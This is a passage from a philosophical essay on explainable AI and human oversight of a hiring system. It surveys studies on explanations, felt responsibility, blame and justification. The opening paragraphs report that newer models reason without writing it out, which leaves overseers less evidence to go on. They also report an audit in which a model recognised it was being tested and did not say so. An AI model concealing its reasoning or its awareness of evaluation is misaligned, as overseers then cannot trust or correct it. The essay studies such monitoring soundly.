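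Both models are old, but their successors may be harder to check. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can reason without writing it out does not necessarily misreport what it does, but people who read its written reasoning have less evidence to judge it by.

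Researchers can also look inside the model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model. One copy turns an activation, a long list of numbers that encodes the model's internal state, into a description in plain English. The other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Since training rewards accurate reconstruction, the description has to carry information about the activation. Training does not directly reward true descriptions, but the descriptions became more informative as it went on. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they revealed cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested but had not mentioned it, and the team confirmed these findings by other methods.

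Anthropic now runs monitors based on such translations, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The translations would also give Herbert only part of what he needs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they can reveal a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from context. If a translation of the hiring model's state mentioned that April is Black, Herbert would know that the model had registered her race, but not whether it affected her score. To find out, someone would have to change that information and see whether the recommendation changed.

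### Whether explanations help people notice errors

Even with an accurate explanation, Herbert may be unable to recognise a bad recommendation. The blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* argues that an estimate of the probability that a prediction is correct would help him directly, but most explanation methods produce something else, such as a score for the importance of each feature. Herbert can use these scores only by combining them with other knowledge. A high score for April's college, for instance, means little to someone who doesn't know that the college is historically Black.

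In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether people can use an AI's explanations. Participants judged the tone of reviews and answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

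A later meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' $g = -0.23$). Receiving explanations made no significant difference. The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so they provide little evidence about explanations from current models. Overall accuracy is also only an indirect measure of how well people catch errors.

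These results are consistent with the 2022 argument, because Baum and colleagues hold that Herbert is responsible once he has the system's reasons, even if he uses them badly. But the results give reason to doubt that explanations will make oversight effective. A false but persuasive explanation could also undermine responsibility. Suppose Herbert learns from a trusted tool that the system rejected April for lack of experience, when in fact it relied on her race. He then has an excuse, because he has good grounds to believe that he is not discriminating, just as he did when he relied on the accreditation.

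### An experiment on felt responsibility

Sterz and Langer helped to test how people see their own responsibility when software narrows their choices. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), their team had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos. Thirty seconds into each one, a sound signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather, and ten seconds later six possible actions appeared. The participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six actions available or greyed out all but four, two or one.

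In the first nine rounds, the AI always left the right action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one. They then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

People with a single option made the fastest and most accurate decisions, but they felt less responsible than people in any other group. They also felt they had contributed less to the crash and known less about it. The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy or felt responsibility among people with two, four or six options. They conclude that designers can remove bad options without making overseers feel less responsible, as long as some meaningful choice remains.

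The paper is inconsistent about how participants judged the AI itself. The abstract says these judgments did not differ between conditions, but the results section reports a significant effect ($H = 11.35$, $p < .01$), with a difference between the group with one option and the group with six. Both sections report no significant effect on judgments of the developer.

The study measured how responsible people felt, which can differ from how responsible they were. In the tenth round, no available action could have saved the drone, so on Sterz's definition nobody had causal power over that crash. Yet people who had several useless options felt more responsible than people who had one. This suggests that pseudo-options can make people feel responsible when they are not. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer such options, but they also conclude from their findings that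 people feel responsible only when they have a meaningful choice, which fits poorly with the result from the tenth round.

The result may have another cause, because people with several options also made more mistakes in the first nine rounds, when they did have a real choice, and may have had those crashes in mind when they answered. A version of the experiment in which everyone crashed only once would distinguish between the two causes. The experiment also varied the number of options, not the explanations, so it cannot show whether explanations make overseers feel more responsible, let alone whether overseers who get them are more responsible.

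### Where the blame goes

Explanations may also change whom other people blame. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) start from T. M. Scanlon's view that we blame people in response to the reasons they acted on. A system that seems to offer reasons for its decisions may therefore seem a suitable target for blame, which would draw attention away from its developers. They cite evidence that people already blame algorithms for bail decisions about as much as they blame human judges. They argue that explanations increase this blame, but did not test this in an experiment.

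The drone study gives it limited support. Participants held the AI and its developer equally responsible, and Faas and colleagues infer that they treated the AI as a moral agent. But participants rated the statement "The system was responsible for the crash of the drone", and someone could agree with that and mean only that the system caused the crash, as a faulty brake can cause an accident.

Lima and colleagues also worry about the people whom a system judges. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan if her income had been 10% higher. This makes it seem that she controlled the outcome, and others may blame her for not improving her application, although she has no real control over the system. Designers decide which explanations people see, so they could exploit this impression. The worry applies more to April than to Herbert, who makes the final decision.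 Lima and colleagues still consider explainable systems necessary for responsible use. They prefer directly understandable models to explanations added afterwards, and they want regulation that stops developers from escaping responsibility.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, claim that the conflict goes deeper. They borrow the oracle machine from the theory of computation, a machine that can pause to query an outside source, in this case a human. In "trivial monitoring", the human can only stop the machine or let it finish. In an "endpoint action", she answers one question at the end, and her answer is the output. In an "involved interaction", she answers many questions along the way, and her answers can change the result. For example, a route planner could offer a driver a single route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out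 the trip with her step by step.

They argue that more questions make the process easier to explain, because each reveals something about what the machine is doing, and one big black box becomes a chain of smaller ones. But a longer chain also makes it harder to tell which human or machine step led to a failure. They call this trade-off unavoidable. Their formal definitions distinguish the arrangements, but they support the trade-off with an informal argument, not a proof.

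It also doesn't apply to the explanations that Baum and colleagues recommend. Herbert makes one decision at the end, and a list of the system's reasons adds no steps that could obscure his part in it. Even for a long interaction, "unavoidable" is too strong, because one could sometimes measure a person's influence. If the machine is deterministic and someone has recorded 20 yes-or-no answers, an investigator can change each answer in turn and see in 20 runs which of them would have altered the result. Testing every combination would take $2^{20}$, or about a million, runs. Measuring influence becomes harder if a changed answer leads the machine to ask different questions.

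### Explanations that nobody has time to read

Chiodo and colleagues discuss a case in which the human had almost no time to react. In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds, and warned the driver 0.2 seconds before the crash. The driver, an Uber employee, had been looking down, allegedly at a phone. Criminal and civil liability fell on the driver, not Uber.

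Even a perfect explanation on the dashboard would have made no difference in those 0.2 seconds. The driver may well be to blame for not watching the road, since the driver had time to look up earlier, but not for failing to act on the warning.

The same problem can arise in offices, though more slowly. Suppose Herbert has to review 200 applications in an eight-hour day, or one every 144 seconds. If he reads four words a second, a 300-word explanation takes him 75 seconds, and he still has to read the application. Baum and colleagues suggest showing only the most relevant reasons at first and giving details on request. This saves time, but it also lets a company claim that the full explanation was always available.

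Whether Herbert was in a position to know then depends on what he could realistically have done. He is responsible for his ignorance if he had an hour to spare and didn't open the explanation, but if his quota left him no time to read it, blaming him would make him a scapegoat. The company can check its logs to find out which is true. If reviewers close the explanation after three seconds on average, they are not reading it, and the manager who set the quota is a better candidate for blame, because she could have looked at the logs and lowered the quota.

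## Whether explainability is valuable only as a means

Reviewers who close each explanation after three seconds get nothing from it. If explanations are valuable only for what people do with them, the reviewers' company might as well not pay for any. Some philosophers think explanations also matter in other ways, and three claims here are easy to confuse.

On the instrumental claim, explanations are valuable because of what they bring about. On the constitutive claim, having or giving an explanation is part of being responsible or treating someone fairly. On the intrinsic claim, an explanation is worth having for its own sake. For comparison, a pianist who wants to perform a sonata practises scales as a means to this, though other exercises might work as well. The slow movement is part of the sonata, so she cannot leave it out. She may also love the slow movement for its own sake and play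 it at home when she has no concert coming up.

### Two readings of "means to responsibility"

The phrase "a means to responsibility" sounds instrumental, but people can also use it for something closer to the constitutive claim. In a single abstract, Baum and colleagues say that explanations are often "the most suitable way" to ensure responsibility, which implies that there are other ways. They then say that the human in the loop "has to have an explanation available", which rules out any substitute.

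Even so, something can be necessary for responsibility without being part of it, just as a pianist needs oxygen to play a sonata but oxygen is not part of the sonata. In Baum and colleagues' argument, as in Sterz's definition, the relevant part of responsibility is knowledge. The explanation serves to provide that knowledge, so it is a means to one part of responsibility.

But "explanation" can refer to the text on Herbert's screen or to what he understands after reading it. On Sterz's account, being responsible includes having some understanding of what the system is doing, and the text is a means to that understanding.

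The constitutive claim does not imply the intrinsic one either. Baum and colleagues want someone to be responsible partly because people who expect blame take more care. If that were the only reason, responsibility would be valuable only as a means, and so would each of its parts.

### Explanations as tools

Sterz and five others co-wrote *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021), which is about a popular purpose of explanations, making people trust a system. The paper cites several experiments in which explanations had no effect on trust or reduced it, although many researchers assume that explanations increase it. Sterz and her co-authors do not find these results surprising, because someone may already trust the system completely, may learn from the explanation that the system is faulty, or may not understand the explanation.

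They advise engineers to aim for trustworthiness instead. On their definition, a system is trustworthy to a person in a context exactly when

1. it works properly in that context, and
2. she would be justified in believing this if she came to believe it.

A hiring system works properly only if it is fair, even if nobody wrote fairness into the specification. The second condition makes trustworthiness relative to a person. A new cancer detector may be trustworthy to the engineer who built it but not to his friend, an oncologist who knows nothing about how it works. The authors present an accurate explanation as one way to give the oncologist the justification he lacks.

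This gives explanations an instrumental role, as Sterz's work on oversight does, but she could still hold that they are also valuable in themselves. By contrast, Alpsancar, Matzner and Philippi (2024) say in *Unpacking the Purposes of Explainable AI* that explainability is not a value in itself, and that those who treat it as an instrument should state what it is supposed to achieve. *Explanation needs and ethical demands* (Alpsancar, Buhl and colleagues, 2025) continues this work by distinguishing four kinds of purpose: developing AI, doing research with it, satisfying its users, and meeting ethical, political or legal demands. An explanation may serve one of these purposes but not another. For example, one that reassures a customer may be useless to her if she wants to contest a refusal.

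One advantage of the instrumental view is that it accounts for cases where nobody needs an explanation. For example, when an algorithm flags a card payment as fraudulent, the bank locks the card until the customer confirms the payment. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, sees no good reason to demand an explanation here, because only the algorithm's performance matters.

The instrumental view also lets a hospital weigh the good that explanations do against the harm of using a less accurate system. The philosopher Alex London has argued that if doctors prefer an explainable system to a more accurate one, some patients' diseases will go undiagnosed. Someone who thinks explanations are valuable for their own sake has to say how many missed diagnoses that value is worth.

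The comparison is harder than London suggests. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, points out that an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions by the people who use it. He cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse and put in less effort than those with a 75% accurate one.

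Buijsman thinks good explanations would make a system's output easier to check, though he accepts that the usual methods have shown little benefit so far. Explanations should also help people correct mistakes. An applicant who accepts every fact the company used may still object to its reasoning, but only if she knows what it was. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still led to better decisions, there would be no argument from outcomes against using it.

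### Explanations as something people owe each other

Buijsman cares about more than outcomes. He draws on Kate Vredenburgh, who holds that people have a right to informed self-advocacy, which requires knowing enough about a system of rules to pursue their goals within it and to hold others to account for mistakes. He also draws on Seth Lazar, who argues that those who use AI to exercise power over others need legitimacy, and that good results alone do not provide it. On both views, it matters that people can influence what happens to them, even if the results would be the same without their influence. An explanation can therefore be a means to something other than better decisions.

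Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, base their argument on the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's view that a duty has authority only if it binds both sides equally. A business owner who demands that a bank judge her loan application on its merits must accept that the bank's employee could demand the same if they changed places. A duty therefore requires two people who can imagine changing places and who share reasons with each other. An AI system cannot take part because it could never be in the applicant's position.

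The employee can take part, but not if her only reason for approving an opaque recommendation is that the AI made it. Brand and Nannini think she then acts as an instrument of the system. An explanation lets her consider the system's reasons and either adopt them as her own or reject them.

This challenges the instrumental view less than it might seem to. A duty to provide something doesn't show that the thing is valuable in itself. Garages, for example, have a duty to repair brakes properly, but brakes are a means. Brand and Nannini themselves say that explainable AI has "instrumental moral value", and Brand has elsewhere called it a means to preserve meaningful human control. Their constitutive claim is about sharing reasons, which they regard as part of any relationship of duty, and the software that reveals the system's reasons is a tool for sharing them.

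Colaner (2022), in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, grants that explanations promote fairness, trust and accountability, but argues that they are also intrinsically valuable because unexplainable systems can be dehumanising. He offers three arguments for their intrinsic value, from participation, knowledge and actualisation, and considers each sufficient by itself.

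If the appeal to dehumanisation means that opaque systems cause people to feel or become less than fully human, then explanations are valuable because they prevent this, and their value is instrumental. To avoid this conclusion, one has to claim that subjecting someone to a system nobody can explain is itself dehumanising, whatever happens next. This is a substantial claim, but it seems to make the value of explanations constitutive, since giving someone an explanation would be part of treating her as a person.

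A better test of intrinsic value is a case that doesn't affect how anyone is treated. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that human players found baffling and later recognised as brilliant. Many of them would have liked to know why it played the move, even if the answer would never have helped them win a game. If understanding is worth having for its own sake, so is an explanation that provides it. But this doesn't help April much, because we can't conclude that anyone owes her an explanation from a value that explanations have even in board games.

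### Justification instead of explanation

Explaining how a system reached an output is different from showing that the output is right. Baum draws this distinction in an interview, Baum and Steffen's *Let's Talk AI with Kevin Baum*, and calls showing that the output is right a question of justification. Babic and colleagues argue that people affected by a decision have a right to a justification, not an explanation. A justification consists of normative reasons for the decision.

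Babic and colleagues give the example of Tom, who learns that an algorithm has placed him low in the queue for a kidney. He needs a morally good reason for his position, such as that other patients need a kidney more urgently. They then suppose that Tom is one of 50 Black patients, all in their twenties and in good health, and that the algorithm has ranked them all behind 50 white patients in their fifties who are in poor health. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify his place, though they consider whether a fair lottery might. Knowing how the algorithm weighted each factor would not make the result acceptable.

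They compare justification to an appeal in court. The appeal judge examines the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion and doesn't ask what actually motivated him. In a footnote, they allow an exception if there is evidence that the trial judge took a bribe. This exception deserves more than a footnote, because a bribe is relevant even if the written opinion is flawless. April's race is similar. If the system marked her down for being Black, Herbert could probably find a respectable reason to reject her afterwards, but that would not undo the discrimination.

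Babic and colleagues could reply that a good justification may have to show that race played no part. But then somebody must find out what the system relied on, and they wanted to do without that kind of fact. An audit might establish what the system relied on without a full explanation.

Robbins gives a neater example of the same difficulty. Someone chooses a chess move because it makes the board look balanced, and it happens to be the best move available. The move is justified, but nobody should rely on her advice for the next one. Robbins therefore wants to know which considerations led to a decision that can do harm, and he says that anyone who cannot explain such a decision does wrong. Whether he demands an explanation depends on the decision, not on whether a person or an AI makes it. His daughter, for example, has to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started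 to dance. Babic and colleagues present their view as a development of his, but they disagree with him about whether the actual considerations matter.

Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, is more pessimistic about the explanations that methods such as LIME can provide. If an algorithm flags a mole as cancerous, the doctor can order a biopsy, so an explanation adds nothing of ethical value. In hiring, however, nobody can verify that a candidate is the best, because even if she does well in the job, somebody else might have done better. People therefore have to evaluate the considerations behind the choice, but Robbins thinks LIME and similar methods cannot reliably reveal them. He compares their output to a translation from a language the reader doesn't know.

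The comparison goes too far, because Herbert can check part of the translation by changing April's college in the application and running the system again. If her score doesn't change, an explanation that attributes it to the college is probably wrong. This test would not reveal every pattern the system uses, so Robbins still has a point when he advises against black boxes for decisions that people must be able to explain.

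### A perfect audit and a silent rejection

Two invented cases help show how these views differ. In the first, an auditor checks every recommendation and tells Herbert whether it is sound and whether race or gender influenced it. Herbert knows that the auditor is always right, but the auditor doesn't give reasons. In the second, Herbert has the system's reasons, meets every condition for responsibility and rejects April on fair grounds, but the company tells her only that she didn't get the job. The answers in the table are inferences from each position.

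| View | Does Herbert lack anything in the audit case? | Does the company wrong April by its silence? |
|---|---|---|
| Kästner and colleagues | No, he has good grounds to believe the system works properly | Left open, though the system may not be trustworthy *to her* |
| Buijsman | Not if outcomes are all that matter, but he cannot explain his decision | Yes, because she cannot argue her own case |
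| Brand and Nannini | Yes, reasons he can adopt as his own | Probably, because he doesn't share his reasons with her |
| Colaner | Yes, because nobody can explain the system | Probably, if the silence dehumanises her |
| Babic and colleagues | Only a justification he could pass on | Yes, if she has a right to a justification |
| Robbins | No, but nobody could carry out such an audit in hiring | Not by silence alone, though she may need reasons for an appeal |

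In the audit case, if Herbert must understand what the system is doing, the auditor has to tell him, and the audit then includes an explanation. If he only needs to know that the recommendation is sound and fair, he already knows that. The case would then be an exception to Baum and colleagues' statement that the human in the loop must have an explanation available.

Brand and Nannini would object that Herbert is merely carrying out the system's decision. But he has his own reason for following it, which is that a flawless auditor has approved it. People often act responsibly on expert advice that they cannot fully reconstruct. If April asks why he rejected her, Herbert cannot tell her, because he knows that a good reason exists but not what it is. This does not reduce his responsibility on Sterz's definition, which does not depend on what he can tell April.

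Without an explanation, April may miss a mistake in her file or fail to learn what she should improve. Paderborn University's *Ethics of explainable AI* adds that it is hard to argue for or against a charge of discrimination without knowing why someone was treated differently. To see whether withholding an explanation is wrong for any other reason, suppose that the rejection was correct, no appeal could succeed, and April is about to leave the profession, so an explanation would no longer be of any use to her.

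Babic and colleagues suggest that giving a justification may still be a way to respect a person and affirm her dignity, even if it doesn't improve the decision, limit anyone's power or help her to contest it. So these critics of explainability accept a non-instrumental value, but attribute it to justifications. Robinson (2024), in *AI and the Value of Explanations*, similarly holds that some explanations are themselves a way of showing respect, and adds that AI cannot give explanations of this kind. If that is right, an explanation from the system is not enough, and April needs one from Herbert.

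A defender of the instrumental view can reasonably reply that a rule requiring companies to give reasons would achieve little if they could ignore it whenever they were sure they had decided correctly, since careless companies are sure too. The company should therefore write to April even if the letter is of no use in her case. This explains much of the intuition, but not why silence would wrong April in particular rather than just weaken a useful practice. The defender can add that the rule works best if each applicant may insist on it. The two sides disagree about whether April's complaint amounts to more than that.

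Whichever side is right, the letter has to give Herbert's actual reasons, because an invented justification would deceive April. If he relied on the system, he needs to know why it produced its output to state his own reasons. The system's explainability is then a means to writing an honest letter, even if sending the letter is part of treating her fairly.

Herbert would not need the system's reasons if he had decided without its help. Buijsman recommends this kind of arrangement and describes a health insurer whose system automatically pays claims that score above a threshold. An employee examines all other claims without help from AI, so somebody can explain every rejection. A company could likewise let its system advance strong applicants and have Herbert judge the rest without its help. April would then get a full account of his decision, but not of why the system had failed to advance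 her. If the system advanced white applicants more readily, she would have had to pass a review that those applicants skipped, and Herbert's letter, though honest, would not mention this.
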